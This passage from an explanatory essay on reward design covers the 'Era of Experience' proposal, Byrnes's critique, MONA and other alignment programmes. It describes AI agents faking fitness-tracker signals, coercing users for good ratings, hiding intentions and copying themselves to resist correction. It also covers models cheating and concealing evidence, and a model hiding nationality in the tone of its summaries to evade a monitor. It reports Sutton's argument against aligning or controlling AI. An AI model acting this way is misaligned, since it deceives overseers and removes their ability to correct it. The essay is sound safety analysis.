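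The distinction therefore depends on when people judge and what they have seen by then. Someone who gives a chatbot's exercise advice a thumbs-up as soon as she has read it is prejudging the advice, but the same thumbs-up is grounded feedback if she gives it after following the advice for a month.

A grounded reward can still be a poor match for the intended goal. A post that makes people angry may get many genuine likes, and a tutor can raise exam results by drilling old exam papers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about rewards that leave something out applies to measured signals as well as to an expert's scores. Grounding ensures that the reward depends on what happened, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes should count.

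Grounded rewards can also take a long time to arrive. A new exercise plan may make the user tired on the first day and lower her resting heart rate only after several weeks. Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent could learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, including future rewards. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the assistant would predict how each might affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and it would correct the model whenever its predictions were wrong. The assistant could then plan, considering strategies that neither it nor anyone else had tried. Much of Byrnes's criticism is about the strategies such a planner might find.

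### A reward that the user can adjust

Silver and Sutton repeat the argument from *Reward is enough* that a single reward may be sufficient to produce broad intelligence if it is pursued effectively enough. But they concede that pursuing one signal "does not on the surface appear to meet the requirements" of a general AI system that users can steer. For example, an assistant that only tried to lower resting heart rates might become very capable, but it would not help someone who wanted to learn Spanish.

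Four years after *Reward is enough*, they concede that the choice of reward is a problem their approach has to solve, although they think it can do so without giving up learning from experience.

They sketch one possible solution, which has two levels and works roughly like this:

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A reward function, which could be a neural network, selects and combines signals that are relevant to the goal and outputs a single number.
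3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase the return from this reward.
4. The user says how satisfied she is, and the system uses her feedback to adjust the reward function.

The simplest combination would be a weighted sum. Here is an example with two signals:

r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that earns the highest return with the current weights, which we can call π_w. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights that lead to the best feedback from the user, F:

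w* = argmax_w E[F(π_w)]

Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward for a hungry and thirsty agent in the same way, but used biological fitness in place of the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that one can regard the user's feedback as the agent's real reward, and the combination of signals as an internal reward that helps the agent earn it.

Suppose the fitness assistant starts with a reward of 1 point for every thousand steps and 1 for every hour of sleep, and is choosing between two daily plans.

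| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward at 1 point per hour | Reward at 8 points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 8 | 8 | 16 | 72 |
| Hard | 20 | 6 | 26 | 68 |

The assistant first pushes the user towards the hard plan. When she reports that she is exhausted, the system gives more weight to sleep. Once an hour of sleep is worth more than 6 points, the moderate plan earns the higher reward.

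The method has an advantage over writing the reward by hand because the user never had to say how many steps an hour of sleep is worth, which she probably couldn't have done. It also takes little of her time. She might give one rating a week, while a tracker that takes a reading every minute produces 10,080. Silver and Sutton consider this one of the main attractions, since a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of learning.

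Between ratings, however, the agent has only the signals to guide it. A single rating also gives the system little information about which signal is at fault. If the reward were a weighted sum of 100 signals, the system would need at least 100 ratings to determine all the weights from feedback alone. At one rating a week, that would take nearly two years. The system would need far fewer ratings if it started with a good estimate of which signals matter for fitness.

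### The case that this would be safer

Silver and Sutton say that learning from experience will increase some risks but also bring several safety benefits. The most important is that people can correct a bad reward function as they go. If an agent making paperclips began to alarm people, the system could change the reward in response, before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise those goals when someone exploits them or causes harm. They add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

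They also expect an agent that keeps learning to cope better with change. A fixed system may fail when hardware breaks or a pandemic alters how people live, whereas an agent that learns from experience could work around the problem. It might also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and stop.

The last benefit of rewards from the world is that physical experience takes time, which may slow how fast AI systems improve themselves. Even if AI helps to design a drug, the trials can't finish overnight. These delays would not affect all learning. AlphaProof generated its 100 million proofs without any physical experiments, and an agent can learn to write software or act in a simulation as fast as its computers allow.

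Silver and Sutton list job losses and misuse among the risks. They also acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own, and that agents may be harder to understand as they move away from human data and human ways of thinking. These last two risks weaken the main safety benefit, because people can't correct a reward function if they don't notice a problem.

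On DeepMind's podcast in April 2025, the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked Silver about a system that minimises a user's resting heart rate, which could achieve a perfect score by bringing the rate to zero. Silver answered that if the user said she was starting to feel uncomfortable, the system would choose a different combination of signals. He did not claim to have a full answer and thought an enormous amount of research remained, but he suggested that such systems might adapt better than today's and therefore be safer.

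This answer works well when harm builds up gradually. If the assistant makes the user train too hard, she has weeks to complain. But the answer doesn't resolve Fry's example if the assistant finds a quick way to stop her heart, because she would have no time to complain.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes agrees that the most powerful future AI systems will probably be reinforcement learning agents that plan and learn from experience. He has worked for years on how to make such agents safe, and he says that neither he nor anyone else has a good plan yet. To avoid disputes about what people really want, he concentrates on clear failures, such as an agent that waits for an opportunity to kill its users. His argument against the two-level proposal has three main premises:

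1. Every combination of signals that the system could choose would reward some dangerous behaviour.
2. An agent that gets reward for good feedback can coerce or manipulate the person who gives it.
3. People can no longer correct an agent once it is able to plan around their corrections.

#### Gaming the signals

Byrnes imagines the fitness assistant attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. It might drug her so that the tracker records more sleep. It might also force her to exercise forever on pain of death and prevent her from switching it off. An assistant with five years to help someone learn Spanish could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, then use the money to hire tutors or bribe the examiner.

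In the example with the two exercise plans, suppose the paint shaker produces 100,000 steps a day and the drugs produce 12 hours of sleep. A plan that uses both would earn 112 points with the original weights and 196 with the corrected ones. It would earn more than either exercise plan with any positive weights, because it records the most steps and the most sleep. Adjusting the weights changes only how the assistant trades steps against sleep, so it can't lower the ranking of a plan that increases both.

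Byrnes compares the set of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of 100 signals leads to dangerous behaviour, a sophisticated method for choosing among them does not help. He acknowledges that the proposal is vague and that he had to guess at the details.

A more complicated reward function might do better, but Byrnes expects each correction to lead a capable agent to the nearest strategy that the correction doesn't rule out. The developer could give no extra points beyond 10,000 steps, which would reduce the benefit of extreme plans, but the paint shaker could then deliver exactly 10,000 steps every day. If the developer required the user's heart rate to rise whenever the tracker records steps, the assistant would have a reason to fake both.

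#### Controlling the feedback

The second premise matters because the user would presumably complain about the paint shaker. Byrnes argues that if the reward depends on her feedback, the agent can increase it by forcing her to give good ratings. If the reward depends on signs of distress and happiness, as Silver suggested on the podcast, the agent can force people to produce more of the right signs, or modify them so that they do.

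The incentive depends on the agent's goal. If the goal is high scores on the current combination of signals, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from changing the combination. If the goal is good feedback, as in Silver and Sutton's footnote, the agent should have a reason to let the system find a better combination, but it also has a reason to take control of the feedback. It would then be in much the same position as the agent with the camera that Cohen and colleagues described.

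#### Planning around corrections

When an agent does the wrong thing, developers currently switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well and will continue to work for a while. He expects it to fail when agents become good enough at planning to plan around the developers' intervention as they would any other obstacle, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. Such an agent might hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself to other computers.

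The fitness example shows how this could happen. With the corrected weights, the assistant earns 72 points a day from the moderate plan and 196 from the paint shaker and drugs. Suppose the user either catches it cheating on the first day and switches it off for good, or never catches it.

With a discount rate of γ = 0.5 per day, honest work is worth 72/(1 − 0.5) = 144 in total discounted reward. Cheating is worth 196 even if the user is certain to catch it, so the assistant cheats openly. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 7,200 and cheating that she never discovers is worth 19,600. The assistant then cheats only if its chance of getting away with it is more than about 36%. When the chance is lower, it behaves like an assistant whose goal is the user's health.

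In this example, making the agent more far-sighted appears to solve the problem. The bad behaviour stops, and returns only when the user probably can't correct it. Byrnes expects something similar in practice. Developers who see early warning signs, such as an agent trying and failing to conceal what it is doing, would probably train away the visible behaviour and carry on.

The calculation assumes that the agent plans to get as much reward as possible. Turner doubts that training usually produces such agents. Byrnes does not think his conclusion depends on this assumption, because an agent that never thinks about its reward could be equally dangerous if it had learned to treat people with indifference.

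He also points out that such a planning agent typically judges plans with its learned value function. The reward can correct the value function only after the agent has carried out a plan. If the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its reward function, the correction comes too late. Like Turner, Byrnes draws a comparison with people who avoid addictive drugs. He adds that some people with alcoholism take medicines that change how rewarding a drink is. We generally approve of this, but someone who had designed the brain's rewards would see it as an agent rewriting its reward function.

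#### Why a polite agent might not be kind

Chatbots based on today's language models mostly seem friendly, and Byrnes accepts this as some evidence that they are not secretly hostile. He explains that they learned to behave by predicting text written by people, most of whom care about others to some extent. A model that learns to predict what a kind person would write next also learns to write it.

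The agents in Silver and Sutton's proposal would learn mostly from their own rewards. If such an agent saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing gets you ice cream, but not that it ought to wait its turn. Byrnes argues that an agent will cooperate only when cooperation serves its other goals, unless its reward function makes it care about people for their own sake. He thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others, but nobody yet knows how that part of the brain works.

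### How much of this applies to current systems

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered in a thread there. Correcting the reward function while an agent is weak deals only with the strategies that agent can find. For example, an assistant that can only send messages will never try the paint shaker, so its user will never have a chance to object to it. This weakens an argument that a defender of the proposal could make, that people would start correcting the reward function while agents were still weak, so it would be fairly good by the time they became powerful.

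Byrnes's first premise already applies in a mild form, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, which was a small-scale version of bribing the examiner. Forcing someone to exercise would require far more power over the world.

The claim that every combination of signals leads to danger is less well supported. Byrnes backs it with examples and a challenge to write a reward function he can't find a way to game. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about imperfect proxies gives the claim some support, but it doesn't show that the policies a proxy overrates would be catastrophic rather than mildly harmful.

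How well a reward works depends heavily on how easy the signal is to fake. A reader commenting under Byrnes's post notes that systems like AlphaZero succeeded where reward hacking was hardly possible. The reader says much the same about mathematics, but not about programming. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but a step counter will also register steps if it is attached to a paint shaker. AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's best evidence for grounded rewards, therefore comes from a field where the reward is much harder to game than it would be for their fitness assistant.

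An agent doesn't have to be very capable to manipulate feedback, either. If users tend to give higher ratings after the assistant praises them, ordinary training will make it praise them more often, whether or not they are getting fitter. The assistant doesn't need to plan this or understand what a rating is. Coercion would require a more capable agent with some way to threaten the user.

The third premise depends most on the agent's capability. An agent can plan around corrections only if it can predict how people will respond, can conceal its intentions and has a reasonable chance of success. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to hide evidence of misbehaviour look like an early form of this, but OpenAI noticed them, so people could still respond.

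Byrnes may have been too optimistic about current systems. In the comments under his post, he suggested that the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in April 2025, was a minor training problem that the big companies would soon fix without new ideas. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than a year later, suggest that developers have trouble correcting this behaviour even in agents that are not yet good at planning around corrections.

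The remaining disagreement is about how long people can keep correcting reward functions. Both sides expect reward functions to contain mistakes and people to fix many of them. Silver and Sutton hope that this can continue as agents become superhuman, while Byrnes thinks it will fail at some level of ability, possibly with little warning. Byrnes considers making the assistant safer by giving it a shorter-term goal, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour, but this would give up the long-term planning that both sides think powerful AI will probably need.

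### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each since started a company to build agents that learn from experience. Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, in Europe's largest ever seed round. By September, it had recruited six people as co-founders, including four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues.

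According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, the company aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe a "superlearner" that learns everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience. It would learn in a world designed to teach it, without pretraining or imitating people.

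This plan is more radical than AlphaProof, which began with human proofs. An agent that never learns from human text can't pick up human kindness from it, so Byrnes's reason for being fairly relaxed about chatbots wouldn't apply. An agent that learns in an artificial world can also gain experience much faster than one that has to wait for drug trials, so the natural brake Silver and Sutton described would be weaker.

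In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver suggests one way the company might assess safety: simulations will show how agents treat others, including less intelligent ones. This could be a useful test, since an agent that exploits weaker agents in a simulation should not be put in charge of people. A good result would be harder to interpret, because an agent that knew it was in a simulation might have the same reason to behave well as the fitness assistant that expects its user to catch it.

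Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports Sutton's view that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes him as saying intelligence "is created and maintained from run-time experience", meaning experience the agent gains while in use.

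Sutton and Javed's main argument for this is what they call the big world hypothesis. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they say that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns in advance will be an approximation that it has to keep updating. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, agents will need a lot of real-world experience, and the natural brake would affect Oak Lab's agents more than those that learn in simulations.

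Sutton described the research plan behind the lab's name in an August 2025 talk, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises. The agent learns a model of the world and plans with it, and every part of the agent learns continually. Each learned weight has its own step size, which controls how quickly the weight changes, and the agent learns the step sizes too. The agent also keeps creating its own abstractions from its experience. Sutton also restated the reward hypothesis and said that he wanted a system that could learn from a single reward number.

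A system's ability to learn from any reward does not determine who chooses the reward or how. As of early October 2026, neither company seems to have published a plan for choosing rewards or a detailed account of how it will keep its agents safe. Continual learning would make any such plan harder to check, because an agent may pass a test before release and later learn to behave in ways the test did not cover.

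## What each view asks of safety research

If almost any reward would make an agent intelligent, then Ineffable Intelligence, Oak Lab and every other developer could choose a safe reward and lose nothing by it. This argument combines the two views of reward:

1. In a rich enough environment, many different rewards would lead an agent to become intelligent.
2. At least one of those rewards is safe.
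3. Developers can therefore use a safe reward without giving up any intelligence.

If the argument is sound, safety is cheap, and a developer under pressure from competitors has no reason to prefer a dangerous reward.

### Whether a safer reward costs capability

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives an example that supports the first step. He expects that an agent like AlphaZero, if given −1 for winning a board game and +1 for losing, would become as good at losing as the usual version is at winning. Reversing the sign of the reward would transform the agent's behaviour without making its learning any less powerful. The cleaning robot's owner can likewise switch to the better reward without making the robot less capable, because it needs much the same abilities under both.

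The second step is unproven. Silver and colleagues claim only that many rewards would work, so every safe reward could be one that wouldn't. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function for a powerful agent probably exists, but that nobody has found it.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as capability, because an agent can keep all its abilities and still get less done. The courier firm that limits its accident risk makes 10 deliveries instead of 20, even though its vans can drive as well as before.

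Silver and Sutton's claim about human judgement is a bigger problem for the argument. They say that an agent can't do much better than its judges if people score its plans before seeing the results. This need not conflict with the idea that almost any reward will do, because the two claims are about different things. A reward for collecting pebbles and a reward for collecting shells both depend on what the agent achieves, whereas an expert's advance score depends on what the expert expects. The pebble argument lets a developer change the goal but does not show that an expert's predictions can replace results.

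In the fitness example, a developer could probably reward progress in Spanish instead of fitness and get an equally capable assistant. But if an expert has to approve each exercise plan in advance, the user gets the jogging plan and a 5% improvement instead of the sprints and a 9% improvement. She also avoids the bad plans that the expert correctly rejects.

A safer reward can therefore leave the agent just as capable if it only changes what the agent aims for. It is likely to make the agent less capable if it makes the agent safer by restricting how it learns to achieve its goal, as several of the proposals below do.

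### Sutton on AI systems with their own goals

An obvious research priority for the capability view is to find algorithms that need less experience to learn from reward. The view doesn't settle what goals the resulting agents should have. Sutton's own view, given in talks and interviews, is that some of them should have goals that people did not choose.

Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a Toronto conference in 2023, called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and asked who should have the authority to define them. Sutton argued that people live together peacefully despite having different goals, so people and AI systems could too, without perfect alignment. He thought it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that some might be more like citizens than tools, but he made an exception for systems such as self-driving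 cars.

Sutton's alternative to control is decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a 2025 keynote in which he described pausing AI, limiting its computing power and aligning it with people's goals as forms of central control. He compared them to controls on speech and trade, and he thinks fear drives all of these. In a lecture in Singapore that June, he warned that central authorities could abuse their power. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he would rather change the surroundings of AI systems than the systems themselves, so that cooperation comes naturally.

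Sutton also expects AI systems, or people enhanced by them, to succeed humanity as it is now. Interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he argued for this in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
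4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He acknowledged that the outcome could be good or bad, but encouraged people to see it positively and said they could choose to regard AI systems as their offspring.

Patel accepted all four steps but objected to the optimism. He said kinship is not enough, because nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis, even though they would be human. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who holds power now, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind he was getting. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but thought they should concentrate on their own lives and families, because they will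 come into conflict if they all try to direct the whole future.

Patel's best argument was that parents can teach a child to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without planning the child's career. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel said that there probably aren't, but that parents manage anyway. Sutton seemed to accept this, and added that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

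That addition brings back much of the problem he wanted to avoid. Change is voluntary only if a powerful AI system will accept a refusal, so someone has to work out how to build a system that will.

Cooperation also depends on the balance of power. Suppose an AI system gets a reward of 3 per step by trading with people. It could instead seize their property, which would give it 5 at once but only 1 per step afterwards, because people would stop trading. With γ = 0.9, trading is worth 3/0.1 = 30 and seizing is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1/0.1 = 14, so it trades. But if people can't retaliate and it can take 5 at every step, seizing is worth 50. In his fourth step, Sutton predicts that the most intelligent beings will gain power, which is when the incentive to cooperate disappears. Many AI systems might keep one another in check, but they could do that without leaving anything for people.

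Byrnes illustrates this point with two examples in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Europeans could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. By contrast, working adults could take everything from their retired parents but don't, because they care about them. Sutton had complained in a talk that people expect AI systems to be terrible before the systems exist. Byrnes replies that Sutton himself readily predicts the abilities of future agents.

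He also accuses Sutton of recognising only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a global dictatorship. A third option is to build it so that it cares about people. Choosing a reward function carefully doesn't require a world government. Sutton's worry about power is still partly justified, though, because a machine that reliably does what its owner wants could make the owner very powerful.

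None of Sutton's political conclusions follow from the capability view. Even if a wide range of goals would produce intelligence, that is no reason to let the machine choose its goal, and it might be a reason for people to choose more carefully. Silver shares Sutton's view of where intelligence comes from but not his political conclusions. Byrnes quotes him as saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On DeepMind's podcast, Silver described a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being, which would require a reward that tracks what people want. Sutton's proposal depends more on laws and institutions that make cooperation worthwhile.

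### Four ways to make a reward track what people want

People who hold the value-tracking view agree on the problem and have quite different plans for solving it.

| Programme | What it assumes | What it would deliver | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the objective | The agent aims at what people want and understands how they make mistakes | An agent that asks questions and accepts correction | The agent becomes wrongly confident, or training gives it another aim |
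| Scalable oversight | People with help can judge work they could not judge alone | Accurate rewards for difficult tasks | The agent finds strategies that its judges can't assess |
| Multi-objective rewards | Someone can list what matters | Trade-offs that people can see and change | The list leaves something out, or the agent exploits how the rewards are combined |
| Reward function design | Some reward function would make a capable agent care about people | An agent that behaves well when nobody is checking | No such function exists, or the agent learns a different motive |

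Uncertainty about the objective, as in the off-switch game, is the only one of the four views that gives the agent a reason to want correction. But this view describes how an ideal agent would reason, and current training doesn't produce agents that reason this way. Its supporters would have to find a training method that does.

**Scalable oversight** means helping people judge tasks that are too hard to judge alone, for example by having one AI system point out flaws in another's work. It fits current training easily, because it improves the reward and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose an AI assistant points out 95% of the flaws in a program, and a programmer recognises 90% of those as real. Together they catch 85.5%, which may be far more than she would have found herself. The agent can still earn reward from the remaining 14.5%, and further training will reinforce those flaws.

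Scalable oversight widens the range of strategies that people can understand, but in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) think that every method proposed so far works only up to a point, and that trained agents may adopt strategies people don't understand. They also warn that training against a weak monitor leaves whatever behaviour the monitor misses. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches it. If the developers make the scanner part of the reward, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner doesn't recognise it.

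**Multi-objective rewards** keep objectives such as safety and legality separate, so that the agent can adjust when priorities change. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that such an agent could also explain its decisions, for instance by reporting that it took a slightly longer route because this halved the chance of hitting someone. They acknowledge that the approach needs more computing power and estimate that it accounts for less than 1% of reinforcement learning research. They recall that when they presented their work in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

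A list of objectives, like a single number, can omit something, and combining the scores can also hide a weakness. If an answer scores 10 for helpfulness, 9 for style and 2 for safety, it averages 7 and beats an answer that scores 6 on all three. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses reward hacking that arises from such combinations. Some developers therefore treat safety as a constraint instead of adding it to the sum. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists this among many partial remedies and concludes that developers need both to reshape the reward and to limit how far training can optimize it.

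Byrnes thinks the field he calls **reward function design** barely exists. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience. Researchers who compare brains to AI study how rewards change what the brain has learned, but hardly any study the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks contain most of the brain's reward function.

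He illustrates the difficulty with lying. A reward function can respond only to detected lies, so a sensible-sounding penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. If a lie gains an agent 1 point and getting caught loses it 5, lying raises its expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. The agent can also gain by learning to lie better.

People often avoid lying even when nobody would find out, and Byrnes wants to know which of the brain's rewards produce this. In his companion post *Reward Function Design*, he treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. He suspects that the brain's reward depends on what a person is thinking as well as what they do, as if a probe were reading the planning system. An AI developer who copied this could penalise the intention to lie, but the agent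 might learn to plan lies in a form the probe does not recognise.

Humans are encouraging evidence but an imperfect model. Byrnes says that the brain's reward function leads to compassion only sometimes, and no person has had the power over others that he expects these agents to have. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubts that any single reward would stay safe under heavy optimisation, and regards reward as one part of a design that also includes pretraining, constraints and tools for inspecting the model. Byrnes accepts that there may be no suitable reward function, and says knowing that would be useful.

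His programme is most urgent if powerful AI comes from agents that learn mainly from reward, as he, Silver and Sutton all expect. If it comes from language models, the brain may be a less useful guide. However, another reader points out that language models are also increasingly trained with reinforcement learning, and that most alignment work on these models studies the few reward schemes in use instead of trying different ones.

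### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, take another approach. Instead of widening the spotlight, they try to keep the agent inside it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it changes what training tries to increase at each step:

Ordinary training: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

MONA: R₁ + A₁

R₁ is the reward for the current step, and A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer can be a person or another model. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's estimates and never from the later rewards that its early steps lead to.

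Suppose the fitness assistant could order a paint shaker today and attach the user's tracker to it tomorrow. With ordinary training, the 100,000 steps the tracker records tomorrow make the assistant more likely to order the shaker. With MONA, the reward for the order depends only on whether an overseer approves of it today, and even an overseer who hasn't guessed the trick has no reason to think that a paint shaker will improve anyone's fitness.

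MONA prevents only tricks that need more than one step. If the house already had a paint shaker, attaching the tracker to it would earn reward immediately. Flattering the user in a single message would also earn immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that MONA must be combined with other methods, such as scalable oversight, and that each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge.

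#### The loan experiment

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash decided whether to approve invented loan applications. It first summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then made a decision from the summary alone, earning +1 if the decision matched the correct label and −1 if it didn't. A second model read each summary and penalised any reference to nationality.

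The researchers built the data so that nationality was a perfect guide. Every application labelled "accept" came from a Welsh applicant and every one labelled "reject" from an English applicant, while deciding by whether income exceeded expenses gave the correct label only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The model with ordinary training scored well above 0.4 while almost never triggering the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Its summary for a Welsh teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by $355 described her debts as very low compared with her income. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the summary included a warning that her margin was extremely low. Changing the nationalities across the applications greatly reduced this model's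 score.

With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities made little difference. Both models had the same rewards. The first step's penalty served as MONA's approval, and the only other change was that the reward for the decision no longer affected how the model learned to write summaries.

One run weakens the experiment's evidence that monitoring teaches models to hide things. The researchers accidentally reversed the penalty in that run, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of its summaries and conveyed it through their tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

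#### What MONA gives up

A perfect score in the loan experiment would have been 1, so using MONA reduced the reward by as much as 0.6 points. The loss was worthwhile because the researchers knew that the extra points came from breaking the rule. If the points had come from a legitimate pattern that no banker had noticed, MONA would probably have lost them too.

The drawback is clearest in Go. In 2016, the DeepMind program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it. However, they prove that a MONA agent can do better than an expert. If the approval equals the return the expert could achieve after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation.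 The agent would be optimal if its overseer had ideal foresight, but no human does.

A designer can restore some of the lost foresight by letting training look several steps ahead. The researchers tried this on a small grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. When approval was inaccurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task, but looking too far ahead led it to block the camera. When hacking took more boxes, the researchers could safely allow a longer horizon. Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many steps the easiest hack takes.

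Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton want more moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the move was good because the reward in Go is exactly right. When the reward might be wrong, a strategy nobody understands could be a discovery or a way of exploiting the error, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Byrnes notes that these two groups of DeepMind colleagues described the same ability in similar language, though Silver and Sutton want to build it and Farquhar's group wants to avoid it. He thinks, with regret, that MONA is too limiting and that powerful AI will probably need long-term goals.

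The two groups also want opposite things from human feedback. Silver and Sutton consider feedback most useful after the user has experienced the consequences of the agent's actions. In MONA, approval must be based on what the overseer expects, not on what happened. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a fixed copy of the model later decided each loan, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. In an independent reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) says the critical open question is how to construct the approval.

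One way to divide the work is by how easy the result is to fake. Agents that write proofs could learn from final results, while an assistant that relies on a fitness tracker, whose readings are easier to fake, would benefit more from MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still monitor them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that most methods that limit optimisation were untested in frontier systems, with MONA an exception. It also warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval MONA relies on. Shah and Farquhar wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's safety team now concentrates more on getting its work into products.

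### Whether reward is the right place to secure values

All of these programmes try to improve the reward or how the agent learns from it. If Turner is right that training an agent on a reward need not make it want that reward, the programmes may be addressing the wrong problem. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* estimates that this and related mistakes have wasted tens of thousands of hours of researchers' time, including work on theorems about agents that seek power.

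On this view, researchers should study which goals an agent learns in training. In an Anthropic experiment on cheating in programming tasks, for example, researchers improved the model's wider behaviour by changing its instructions rather than its reward. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* found that training a model only on honest answers still made it cheat more.

These results show that a good reward is not sufficient, but the reward still matters. The model in Anthropic's experiment learned to cheat because cheating earned reward. A developer who ignored the reward would need some other way to counteract behavior that training kept reinforcing.

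Byrnes's programme already allows for much of this. He wants a reward that would cause an agent to care about people, rather than one that would be safe to maximise. This is close to Turner's advice to ask what kind of thinking a reward will produce. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* distinguishes designing a reward from designing a motivation, and asks why anyone who could write the right motivation in code would need a reward at all, since they could put that motivation directly into the agent's planner. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing*, had already proposed designs that combine reward maximisation with other components intended to keep the agent aligned.

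For agents that do learn their goals from reward, researchers need a way to find out what those goals are. They found out what the CoinRun agent had learned only because they thought to move the coin away from the end of the level, and a test is much harder to design for a goal that nobody has thought of.
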